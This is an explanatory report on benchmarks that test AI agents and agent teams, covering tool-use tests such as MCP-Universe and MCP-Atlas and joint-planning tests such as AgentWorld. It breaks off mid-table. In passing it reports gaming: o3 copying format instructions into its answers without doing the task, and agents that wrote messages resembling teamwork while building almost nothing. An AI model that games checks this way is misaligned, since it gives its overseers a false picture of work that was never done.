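# Benchmarks of collaboration and planning in teams of AI agents, and the failures they reveal

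## What a team of AI agents is and how a benchmark tests one

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions in a loop, through software tools, until it finishes a task or something stops it. Two or more agents that work on one task or in one shared environment form a multi-agent system, or team for short. Each agent has its own context, which is the text the model receives as input when it produces its next output. A benchmark for teams is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models, tools and ways of organising the work.

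Single agents and teams were both in commercial use by the end of 2026. In posts from that November, the AI company Anthropic describes agents that run indefinitely, an agent at the company Curative that negotiates more than 2,000 provider contracts a week, and a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with an early version of the model Claude Fable 5.2. These are a vendor's accounts of its own products. Whether a team is worth using is still an open question even for those who sell them. A post from October advises developers to use fewer subagents (agents that a main agent starts for one part of a job), because folding their work back into the main agent can improve quality and cut cost.

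### From a model to an agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a stateless response generator, which keeps no memory between requests and cannot look up facts or change anything outside the conversation. Programmers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that runs a loop. The model writes some reasoning and names a tool and its settings, such as a flight search for 12 June. The software runs the search and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

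The standard form of this loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose title joins "reason" and "act". At each step the agent picks an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. Yao and colleagues added thoughts to the set of possible actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and returns no result, but it stays in the context and influences later steps. They compare this to a cook who finds no salt, reasons that soy sauce will do, and carries on.

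"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested a loop of alternating thoughts and actions on Google's PaLM-540B, with a simple Wikipedia search tool, and classified a sample of the runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools, and for none with ReAct. Reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47%, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The loop is still in use, although PaLM-540B is long obsolete.

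The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. Testing a model as an agent requires a harness, so every agent score measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. The trace is the full record of messages, tool calls and results in one run.

Many harnesses now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as an open standard that replaces separate custom connections to each data source. The owner of a service exposes it through a program called an MCP server, and any AI application that follows the standard can connect. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month. Benchmarks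 such as MCP-Universe test agents on MCP servers.

### One task, several agents

A system is a team of agents if it has more than one separate reasoning loop. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) count a system as single-agent when one model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequence, even if it uses many tools or reviews its own work.

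Suppose six friends in three cities want a long weekend in Lisbon for at most €600 each. One agent could handle the whole request. In a team, an orchestrator (the agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results) might split it into flights, lodging and activities, and give each part to a worker along with the dates and the budget. The flight worker searches and reports that everyone arrives on Friday at an average fare of €210. This report is a hand-off, the passing of a task, result or other information from one agent to another. It omits that the last flight, which carries two of the friends, lands at 23:40. The lodging worker, which never sees the flight results, picks a cheap apartment where guests must collect the keys by 22:00. The orchestrator merges the parts into an itinerary, and a final checker confirms that the total stays under €600 per person.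 Every worker has done what the orchestrator assigned, but the two friends on the last flight can't get into the apartment on Friday night.

The lodging worker was acting under partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the state of the world. Even a lone agent has to query for fares it cannot see, and Kim and colleagues treat hidden information as a defining property of agentic tasks. In a team, whatever one agent has learned is also hidden from the others until some agent passes it on. Mistakes spread through the same messages. Qi and colleagues describe how one invented fact or misrouted message can pass through successive rounds until it is hard to find where the problem began.

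### Five arrangements

Most comparisons use some version of the five arrangements that Kim and colleagues tested. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the models of December 2026. The researchers measured overhead by the number of extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the turns one agent takes.

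| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the result comes about | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nobody | The agent finishes the task alone | 0% |
| Independent agents | Each worker with an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | 58% |
| Orchestrator with workers | The orchestrator with each worker | The orchestrator reviews and combines work over several rounds | 285% |
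| Peer team | Every agent with every other | Agents debate in rounds until they agree | 263% |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each worker, and some workers with each other | The orchestrator combines work after exchanges between peers | 515% |

In a peer team, agents coordinate by messages and none is in charge. Its overhead of 263% means it takes more than three and a half times as many turns as one agent, and whether the extra turns improved the result depended heavily on the task. Researchers can separate causes by comparing arrangements. Independent agents work in parallel but never communicate, so a difference between their results and a peer team's suggests that communication is the cause.

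Commercial systems are less tidy. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes workers that keep running and claim jobs from a shared queue, and agents that coordinate through a common database without a manager. With a common database, work can continue when any one agent stops, but agents can also get stuck in a loop of responding to each other's findings, which adds to the cost. Direct messaging between agents is fairly new in practice. Schmid wrote in *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (May 2026) that it had been too fragile with earlier models. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for this feature of its coding tool, describes it as experimental and off by default.

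### What teams are for, and what they cost

The plainest reason to use several agents is speed. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to work on one codebase. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, and for $20,000 in usage fees, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. But agents working in parallel can duplicate each other's work or edit the same file in incompatible ways. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, reports that in early, failed attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, agents lost track of the state of the project and repeated work until they had a shared map of which statements depended on which. The later, successful run took a little under two weeks and, by Anthropic's count, about six billion output tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). In more ordinary use, a single agent uses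 about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, according to a 2025 Anthropic post discussed by the software developer Simon Willison.

Another reason is that contexts fill up. Willison notes in *Subagents* that models generally have a limit of around a million tokens, and that benchmarks often report better results below 200,000. A subagent starts with an empty context, reads the forty web pages, and returns a paragraph, but the agent that receives it doesn't see what the paragraph omits. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) describes this loss using information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context, and M a message that an agent writes from C. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), which means the message can carry at most as much information about the answer as the context did, and it usually carries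 less. An agent that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as one that read only M.

Real models read long contexts imperfectly. If noise or length keeps a single agent from using much of C, a well-made summary can help it more than the original. Tran and Kiela's inequality does not rule out an advantage for teams in such cases, because it compares a message with the full context rather than with the part a model manages to use.

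Roles let agents specialise. Claude Code, for example, includes a subagent for exploring code that can read files but not change them, and users can run it on a cheaper model. But a specialist may find something that matters mainly to another agent. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a security reviewer finds a flaw in the login system that also affects the architecture reviewer's work. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and forward the finding, and details tend to get lost after several such hand-offs.

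A lecture from UT Austin recommends giving the finished change to a reviewer with a fresh context, because an agent reviewing its own work still has its earlier justifications in its context and easily agrees with them. The reviewer doesn't have to be more capable than the agent that made the change, but it does need criteria. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve nearly anything. The checker in the Lisbon example had a criterion, the budget, but it was the wrong one.

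### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark task consists of a starting situation, an instruction and a definition of success. The environment is whatever the agent can inspect and change, such as a copy of a code repository or a mock airline with a working database. The agent's harness is the software that lets the model act, while the evaluation harness sets up the environment, starts the runs, records traces and collects scores. Because the same agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, careful benchmarks run each task several times. They may report pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single try, or the stricter pass^k, the share it solves in all k tries.

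The scorer determines what counts as success, and there are two main ways to build one. Execution scoring uses a program to inspect what the agent left behind. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends by announcing "Your flight has been booked"; the scorer checks for a reservation in the database and disregards the announcement. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. Execution scoring is fast and repeatable, but it can reject valid solutions that its designers didn't anticipate. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, had the agent write a script without specifying where to save it, but the scorer checked only one location, so a correct script saved elsewhere could fail. In a flight-booking test, the model Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole in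 the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

It is hard to check with ordinary code whether a travel itinerary is pleasant or a research report covers its subject. Benchmarks for such tasks use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels other models' output, usually against written criteria. An LLM judge can accept varied answers, but it can also give different verdicts on the same work, so its designers need to compare its verdicts with people's.

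Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used OpenAI's o1 model to label failures in team traces and compared its labels with those of human experts. With worked examples in its prompt, o1 agreed with the experts on 94% of labels but found only 77% of the failures they had marked. The paper's figures imply that about one label in six was positive, so a judge that never reported a failure would have scored around 84%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 with the examples and 0.58 without them. A judge of that quality can show which failures are common across a thousand traces, but its verdict on any single trace is much less reliable.

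### Why the solo baseline matters

A team's score means little by itself. If five agents solve 70% of a set of tasks, a reader also needs the solo baseline, which is the score one agent would get doing all the work with the same model, the same tools and as much computation. Researchers have often compared teams with a single quick run instead. Five agents debating for two rounds make about ten model calls, while the quick run makes one. This comparison can't separate the effect of collaboration from that of extra computation, because models do better with more attempts and longer reasoning even when agents don't communicate.

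*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how far comparing a team with a single run can mislead. Across 14 pairings of models and question sets from an earlier study, a single run averaged 0.670 and a debate among five agents averaged 0.715, so the debate appeared to help. But a plain majority vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate averaged 0.747, so on average the debate lowered the score and used more compute. The paper also audits nine studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single run, the team lost its advantage once the baseline could also take several samples.

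Majority voting works for questions with short answers, but not for tasks such as building a compiler. Kim and colleagues also argue that results from static questions are a poor guide to tasks in which agents act over many steps. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a different comparison, in which several agents work separately and one more model call reads all their outputs and writes the final version.

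His rule for interpreting unequal budgets is useful beyond debates. If a solo run matches the team's performance without using more resources, coordination has brought no gain. Coordination can be credited with a gain only if the team beats a solo run that used at least as many resources. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) also compares teams and solo runs at equal total resource use, and it counts each message twice, once for the sender that writes it and once for the receiver that reads it.

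Equal budgets are hard to arrange. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same limit on total steps, but the number of steps they used could still differ. Tran and Kiela fixed the number of reasoning tokens and tested Qwen3, a DeepSeek-R1 model and Gemini 2.5. They found that a single agent matched or beat teams on multi-step questions at all but the smallest budget. With Gemini, however, the visible reasoning from a single call levelled off far below the token limit, while a team produced more across its several calls, so the two probably did different amounts of reasoning despite having the same budget.

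What the baseline measures also depends on how information is divided among the agents. When every agent starts from the same prompt, messages between them cannot add information about the answer, so a team can outperform a single agent only by using computation better. Messages can add information when each agent holds a different piece of the evidence. In a minimal example from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, three agents each hold one random bit and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. An agent that knows only one or two of the bits can do no better than a coin toss, but the three agents can be certain if they combine their bits. A single agent given all three bits could solve the task easily, so comparing its score with the team's shows how much the team loses by having to communicate.

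## Benchmarks of single agents using many tools: MCP-Universe and similar tests

To judge what a team of agents gains or loses, we first need to know how well one agent handles the same tools. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 231 tasks on 11 working MCP servers, which offer 133 tools in total. The servers connect to real services, so an agent can look up actual share prices or create real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

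The tasks fall into six domains: finding places and routes with Google Maps, managing code on GitHub, analysing companies with Yahoo Finance, building scenes in the 3D program Blender, operating a web browser with Playwright, and searching the web. A few supporting servers supply things like the date, the weather and a calculator.

Researchers at the software company Salesforce wrote the tasks by hand. They discarded any task that models could do easily without the servers or could solve consistently within five tries with them. This makes the benchmark hard by design, so a 40% success rate doesn't mean an agent would fail 60% of ordinary requests.

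### From prompt to score

A task is a triple τ = (G, C, T), where G is the goal, C is the initial context with any background information, and T is the set of available tools. T combines the tools of every server the harness connects for that task. In the main experiments, the harness connects only the servers the task needs. For a model m and an agent design a, E(m, a, τ) equals 1 if the run meets the task's success criteria and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate is the average of E over all 231 tasks.

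One GitHub task requires the agent to create a repository named ai-code-reviewer with three branches, which are parallel versions of a project's files. The agent must put two files with prescribed contents on the main branch, a piece of Python code on the second, and a copy of a training script from another organisation's repository on the third. It must then open a pull request (a proposal to merge one branch into another) with a given title and description.

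The harness starts the GitHub server and runs the model in a ReAct loop, in which each reply must follow a fixed format and may call only one tool. The run ends when the model gives a final answer or runs out of steps. Small programs called evaluators then check the requirements. One of them requests the list of branches from GitHub and looks for each required name. An agent that left out a branch would fail the task even if it passed all the other checks.

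The benchmark has 84 evaluators of three types. Four format evaluators check that the answer has the required form. Another 32 static evaluators compare the answer with a fixed fact, such as a past share price. The other 48 are dynamic and fetch the correct answer at the moment of scoring, because some answers, such as the price of a flight five days from now, change every day. In one investment task, the evaluator recalculates the profit and rejects any answer more than 50 cents off.

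Luo and colleagues decided against an LLM judge because it has no access to today's prices and may score some writing styles higher. Their own method can misgrade an answer if a price changes between the agent's search and the evaluator's.

MCP-Universe tests whether one agent can choose and operate tools over several steps, but it does not test cooperation. Salesforce's software can run workflows with several agents, but every configuration on the leaderboard and in the paper's main comparisons uses one model in one agent framework. The nearest thing to a second agent appears in a side experiment, where an extra model call shortened each tool result. Luo and colleagues call this a summarization agent, though it takes no actions of its own.

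### Reading one row of the leaderboard

OpenAI's GPT-5, running in a ReAct loop with high reasoning effort, ranks first in a November 2025 copy of the project's leaderboard.

| Domain | Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location navigation | 45 | 12 | 26.67% |
| Repository management | 33 | 10 | 30.30% |
| Financial analysis | 40 | 27 | 67.50% |
| 3D design | 19 | 11 | 57.89% |
| Browser automation | 39 | 17 | 43.59% |
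| Web searching | 55 | 25 | 45.45% |
| All | 231 | 102 | 44.16% |

The leaderboard also gives an average evaluator score, which is the average share of checks an agent passes per task. GPT-5-High scored 62.82%. Its 102 solved tasks account for 44.16 points of this, so the other 18.66 points must come from its 129 failed tasks, where it passed about a third of the checks on average. Many failed tasks were therefore partly completed, although some of the credit is for little more than correct formatting. At medium effort, GPT-5 passed 89% of format checks but only 62% of static and 66% of dynamic ones.

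Small differences between scores mean little. On 231 tasks, a success rate of 44% has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, and GPT-5 solved 101 tasks at medium effort and 102 at high effort. Scores within a domain are even less precise, because one Blender task changes the Blender score by more than five points.

### The same model in different harnesses

OpenAI's o3 solved 61 tasks (26.41%) with ReAct and 73 (31.60%) with OpenAI's own agent kit. Eight of the 12 extra tasks were in financial analysis. A commercial harness can also do worse than ReAct's simple loop. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking (lengthy reasoning before it answers) solved 70 tasks (30.30%) with ReAct and 61 (26.41%) in the coding tool Cursor.

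Cursor's whole deficit comes from web searching, where it solved 4 of 55 tasks and ReAct solved 13. On the other 176 tasks, the two harnesses solved 57 each. Luo and colleagues suggest that Cursor may have relied on its built-in tools instead of the benchmark's servers. If so, the lower score reflects a poor fit between one harness and one set of tools, and it says little about Cursor's quality in general. (The paper labels the model in Cursor as plain Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 68 tasks with ReAct, so Cursor comes out behind on either reading.)

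Differences of 9 or 12 tasks could be partly luck, because the models ran at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run. Luck can't explain the differences in scores for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Luo and colleagues found that it couldn't follow their ReAct prompt, so they ran it in OpenAI's agent kit, where it solved 26 tasks and came last of the 16 models in the paper. On the later leaderboard, it solved 59 tasks when it called tools through its native interface and 72 with HarmonyReAct, a variant of ReAct. That last score would have placed it third in the original ranking.

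### Overflowing context, unfamiliar tools and uneven domains

Tools often return far more text than an agent needs. The Google Maps server sends details of many places at once, the browser tool may send the full code of a web page, and Yahoo Finance sends figures for every day in the requested period. All of this text stays in the context, which grows with each step until it exceeds the model's limit or the model can no longer pick out the relevant information.

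As a remedy, Luo and colleagues used an extra model call to summarise the relevant information in each tool result in fewer than 500 words. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both solved more location tasks with these summaries, but in browser automation and financial analysis the summaries made no difference or lowered the score. This may be because these tasks often depend on one exact value in a long page or table, and a summariser can't always predict which value a later step will need. Tran and Kiela's inequality describes the same risk for messages between agents.

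Agents also make mistakes with tools they don't know. To get a share price from the Yahoo Finance server, an agent must give different start and end dates. Models often entered the same date for both, which caused an error. Luo and colleagues tried adding an exploration phase, in which models could experiment with the tools before starting the task. GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.08% to 30.77% in browser automation, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 55.00% to 62.50% in financial analysis. Each gain amounts to three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse at browser automation, and GPT-4.1 did no better in financial analysis, so the evidence that exploration helps is weak.

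Agents can perform worse when they have more tools. With seven servers and 94 tools connected to every task, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 5 of the 45 location tasks, down from 10, and GPT-4.1 solved 6 of the 39 browser tasks, down from 9. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, 2025) focuses on this difficulty, with 95 everyday tasks for which an agent must find the right tools among 527 on 70 servers.

Performance also varies widely by domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using its native tool interface, solved 32 of 40 financial tasks but only 4 of 33 repository tasks. This is probably partly because many financial tasks involve fetching some data and calculating a figure, while a repository task can require half a dozen changes, all exactly right. Location tasks can be just as exacting. In one, the agent must find the restaurant or petrol station closest to the midpoint of a drive from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur, and a restaurant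 must have a rating of at least 4.2.

The model o3 sometimes copied the format instructions into its answer without doing any of the work. But most models had little trouble with the format, and Luo and colleagues conclude that wrong content caused most failures.

### MCP-Bench and MCP-AgentBench

MCP-Universe has relatively few servers, and people wrote all its tasks. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses 28 servers with 250 tools, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote its tasks. The model looked for chains in which one tool's output could serve as another's input, wrote a task around each chain, and then rewrote the task as a vague, conversational request that doesn't name any tools. People inspected the results. One of the 104 tasks is to plan a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver, with driving times, weather forecasts, park alerts and campsites. The harness connects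 ten irrelevant servers to every task, which adds more than 100 tools that the agent must ignore.

In MCP-Bench, programs check whether each tool call names a real tool, has valid settings and runs without an error. An LLM judge, again o4-mini by default, scores how well the agent completed the task, used its tools and planned. GPT-5 came first with 0.749, followed by o3 with 0.715 and gpt-oss-120b with 0.692. These are graded scores rather than success rates, and they match a simple average of four parts. For GPT-5, those were 0.995 for valid tool calls, 0.753 for task completion, 0.758 for tool use and 0.494 for planning.

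This method inflates the scores of weak models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored only 0.181 for planning but got 0.428 overall, mostly because it scored 0.921 for valid calls. Almost every model could produce a valid call, but models differed more in whether they made sensible calls in a sensible order. Even the best models scored below 0.4 for avoiding redundant steps and running independent steps in parallel. GPT-5 averaged 79 tool calls per task, while o3 averaged 28.

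The judge is the weakest part of the design. Human reviewers rated their agreement with its scores at 1.43 on average, on a scale where 1 means partial agreement and 2 means full agreement. The judge and the three highest-scoring models are all OpenAI models, so the judge may be somewhat biased towards answers that resemble its own.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *MCP-AgentBench* to find out which features make a task hard. They selected 33 of 369 servers, with 188 tools in total, and created 600 questions in six equal groups. The groups differ in whether a question needs one server or several, and in whether it requires a single tool call, several independent calls, or a sequence in which each call depends on the one before. An LLM judge passes or fails the agent's final answer by comparing it with a reference answer. On a sample of 60 answers, the judge agreed with the majority of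 three human experts 92% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.73).

Most models did worse when a question needed several servers. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception when using its native tool interface, averaging 56% on questions needing one server and 60% on those needing several. Guo and colleagues found that it tended to answer simple questions from memory but use the tools for harder ones. Scores here also depended on the harness. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had the best score of all with ReAct, at 64.7%, but scored only 40.2% with native tool calls, where it often failed to make a call at all and ended the run early.

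Guo and colleagues wanted repeatable results, so they left out servers that keep information from one request to the next. Their benchmark therefore has nothing like the GitHub task, in which each action changes what the next one will find. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark with a similar name, goes further and simulates the tools, so its tests don't rely on outside services.

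| | MCP-Universe | MCP-Bench | MCP-AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and tools | 11 and 133 | 28 and 250 | 33 and 188 |
| Tasks | 231 | 104 | 600 |
| Scorer | Programs | Programs and an LLM judge | LLM judge |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.44% solved | 0.681 out of 1 | 49.2% solved |
| Kimi K2 | 19.05% solved | 0.629 out of 1 | 59.8% solved |
| Best model | GPT-5-High, 44.16% | GPT-5, 0.749 | Qwen3-235B, 64.7% |

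All the figures for MCP-Universe and MCP-AgentBench come from ReAct runs, and every model in the table dates from 2025. The ranking of models depends on the test. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about ten points above Claude Sonnet 4 on MCP-AgentBench and about ten points below it on MCP-Universe.

### How close these tests are to being solved

There is little recent evidence about MCP-Universe. LLM Stats' *MCP-Universe* page, last updated in June 2026, lists only one score, the 45.9% that DeepSeek reported for its model V3.2. An experimental version of that model had scored 19.91% with ReAct on Salesforce's leaderboard. Without runs of both versions in the same harness, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the model. The benchmark may be much easier for the models of late 2026, but these scores are not enough to tell.

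The best current figures come from a similar test, *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers. The data company Scale maintains its leaderboard. As of late October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 passed 88.1% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.2%, with margins of error of about two points. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from November 2025, passed 50.1%.

Of the tests with recent results, MCP-Atlas is the closest to being solved, but its passing mark is lenient. Scale divides the reference answer into separate claims, and an LLM judge gives the agent 1, 0.5 or 0 for each. An average of 0.75 is enough to pass, so an answer can pass with one claim in four completely wrong, whereas MCP-Universe would fail an agent for one missing branch. MCPMark is also demanding. In its 2025 results, the best model completed 52.56% of tasks on a single try and 33.86% on all four tries.

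MCP-Atlas scores also depend on the harness and the judge. In April 2026, Scale upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Its page gives Claude Opus 4.5 a pass rate of 62.3% in an older passage and 69.8% in the rescored table. MCP-Atlas reports that changing the judge shifted scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points, more than the gap between the two leading models.

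The typical failure may be changing as models improve. In Scale's breakdown, averaged over models, the model never called a tool in 36% of failed runs, and in 26% it started correctly but stopped too soon. In *MCP-Atlas*, faulty or missing tool calls are the main problem only for some of the weaker models. Nearly two-thirds of all the failures diagnosed there are errors of thinking, and *MCP-Atlas* recommends work on when agents should stop and how they should check their answers against the tools' output. The two analyses sort failures differently, so this comparison is rough.

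### From one agent to a team with the same tools

If the agents in a team run the same model with the same tools, they will probably misuse those tools in the same ways. Joining a team won't by itself stop an agent from calling Yahoo Finance without the two different dates it needs, and a reviewer that runs on the same model may not catch the error.

Some single-agent results suggest that dividing the work would help. Claude Sonnet 4 solved twice as many location tasks when it had only the relevant servers, so a worker with only map tools might do better than one agent with every tool. The long results from Google Maps would also stay out of the other agents' contexts. But the worker would have to summarise its findings, and in the summariser trial, summaries helped in one domain but not in two others.

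Single-agent scores can't show whether a team would do better, because an agent working alone never has to communicate with another agent. In the ai-code-reviewer task, the same agent creates a branch and opens the pull request, so the branch's name is already in its history. If two agents shared the job, the second would need to learn the name, wait until the code was in place and avoid creating the same branch. If this went wrong, the evaluators would detect a missing branch or a faulty pull request, but they couldn't distinguish a coordination failure from an ordinary mistake with a tool.

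The scores are also hard to apply to parts of a task. GPT-5-High failed 33 of 45 location tasks, but an orchestrator might only ask a worker for the driving time between two addresses. The benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent gets that right.

Researchers could still use the 231 tasks to measure the coordination gap, which is the solo baseline minus the team's score on the same tasks. They couldn't simply take the solo baseline from the existing leaderboard, because changing the harness raised gpt-oss-120b from 26 solved tasks to 72, or 20 percentage points. A difference that large could easily hide whatever the team gained or lost by working together.

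## Tests of joint planning with divided information

Researchers measure coordination with tasks that no agent can finish alone, because each agent has only some of the facts, skills or tools, or works in only one part of the environment.

The benchmark in *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes place in an online role-playing game. In one simple task, three agents have 25 rounds to make a magic staff. The lumberjack has an axe, the woodworker can carve sticks, and the wizard has a bead. One log makes four sticks, and a staff takes five sticks and the bead.

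To succeed, the agents must plan jointly. They must split the goal into jobs and match each job to an agent that can do it. They also need to put dependent steps in order, such as getting logs before making sticks, and allocate enough resources to each step. The woodworker needs two logs, because one would leave the team a stick short. The agents have to coordinate their timing, since the wizard can't assemble the staff before the sticks arrive and shouldn't spend ten rounds waiting for them. If something goes wrong, such as a delivery of the wrong item, they have to replan while they still have rounds left.

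### Milestones and schedules: two tests from 2025

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to score teamwork separately from results. Its agents work together to write research proposals, build structures in Minecraft, diagnose database faults and write software. In two other scenarios, they compete at bargaining and at Werewolf, a party game of deception. The five models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are long out of date, but the scoring method is still a useful reference.

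An LLM judge follows each run, records when the team reaches a milestone and notes which agents contributed. With N agents and M milestones, where agent j contributes to n_j of them, the team's score is

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M).

If four agents reach all four milestones of a task and every agent contributes to every milestone, the score is 16/16, or 1. If they divide the work perfectly and each reaches one milestone, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. The formula therefore penalises division of labour, and the penalty grows with the size of the team. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as they increased the team from one agent to seven. They attributed the decline to the added complexity of collaboration, but the formula alone could have caused it.

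The judge also rated how well the agents communicated and planned. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75 out of 100, and the lowest task score, 0.21 out of 100. Its agents evidently wrote messages and plans that looked like good teamwork but built almost nothing.

*REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) focuses on schedules and the events that disrupt them. Its eleven problems include campus tours, rides to an airport, a wedding, a Thanksgiving dinner, disaster relief, building a data centre and stock forecasting. Researchers can make a problem harder by adding parallel strands of work, dependencies between strands, or disruptions such as road closures, flight delays, fuel shortages and earthquakes that hold up shipments.

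In the basic ride-sharing problem, four passengers need to reach the airport, and three cars can carry two passengers each. Two cars are enough, and the best plan covers 87 km. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o-Task, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, both sent all three cars, which drove a total of 123 km. Every passenger arrived on time, so a test that checked only deadlines would have missed the unnecessary third car.

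The Thanksgiving problem shows why replanning is hard. The turkey needs four hours in the oven with somebody at home, and several relatives are travelling to Boston for dinner at six. James is due to land at 1 pm, but at 10 am the family learns that he will land at 4 pm. A good planner would start adjusting the plan at 10 am, perhaps by sending the brother who is driving from New York to fetch his sister from the airport. Geng and Chang report that the systems of the time changed nothing until 1 pm, when James failed to arrive. *ALAS* (2025) applies the same idea to factory scheduling, with disruptions that include machine failures and late changes to orders.

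REALM-Bench is more a collection of problems than a finished test. The paper reports few scores, and it gives the data centre's target as one million chips in one place and 100,000 in another. One agent can read each whole problem, so REALM-Bench can test all the parts of planning without testing whether agents share what they know.

### AgentWorld: long tasks with divided skills

AgentWorld divides skills, equipment and starting positions among the agents. Five people wrote its 100 main tasks, which involve 3 to 20 agents, and Claude Opus 4.5 generated 100 variants of them. In one eight-agent task, a leader coordinates two teams of lumberjacks in a forest and a group of miners in the mountains. A crafter needs materials from both places to forge a pickaxe.

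The agents take turns. In each round, an agent receives a description of its surroundings and calls one of 13 tools. It can't see what the others observe, think or have done, so the agents can coordinate only by chat. At the end, a short program checks the state of the game, for example whether anyone is holding a staff. MASBench, another benchmark from 2026, also tests teams under partial observability.

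The paper advertises tasks of more than 50 rounds, but the limits actually range from 25 to 55 and average 38.

| Model | Tasks solved | Checkpoints reached | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 71.5% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 62.7% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 62.6% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 43.5% | 7.5 |

These are the smaller, cheaper models of their families, so the best result, 52.0%, is weak evidence of what the strongest models of December 2026 could do. The gap between checkpoints reached and tasks solved is more informative, because it shows that teams often did much of the work but failed to finish.

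Sending more messages did not lead to more success. Each message uses up an agent's turn, and in failed tasks GPT-5 Mini spent 26% of its actions on chat. DeepSeek's agents started communicating too late, sending their first message around round 5. Shu and colleagues sorted 61 faulty messages from Gemini 3 Flash and found that the largest group, with 23 messages, was out of date or redundant, such as a question about sticks after the wizard had already made the staff.

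To check that the tasks need a team, the researchers gave one Gemini 3 Flash agent every role and item. It solved 28.6% of the tasks, far fewer than the team. But each agent gets one action per round, so ten agents can take ten actions while a lone agent takes one. Runs averaged 28 rounds for the lone agent and 26 for the team, so the team could take many more actions in total. The tasks clearly need many agents, but this comparison doesn't measure how well the agents coordinated.

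Other variations come closer to isolating the effect of communication. The team solved 22.9% of the tasks without chat, 17.6% without chat but with a plan written by people, and 60.0% when one agent read every message and directed the others. These percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 34 or 35, so they probably come from a 35-task subset on which the ordinary team solved 54.3%. If so, the team solved 11 more tasks with chat than without it, and adding a director raised the total by only two more.

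With the fixed plan, the team completed about two fewer tasks. That difference is too small to show that the plan did harm, but the plan clearly didn't replace communication. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents who couldn't talk had no way to check on their teammates or repair the plan when an assumption failed. Even with a director, the team failed 40% of the tasks, so better communication alone would not be enough.

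### Tracing which actions contributed

A team can pass a task because one agent does all the work while the others wander about. To detect this, Shu and colleagues propose a measure called causal collaboration effectiveness, or CCE. An LLM judge first identifies the actions that directly achieved the goal. It then moves backwards through the run, one round at a time, and marks every action that helped make an already marked action possible. If C is the set of marked actions and T the set of all actions, then

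CCE = |C| / |T|.

A failed run scores zero. Here is an invented five-round run of the magic staff task, with the contributing actions in bold.

| Round | Lumberjack | Woodworker | Wizard |
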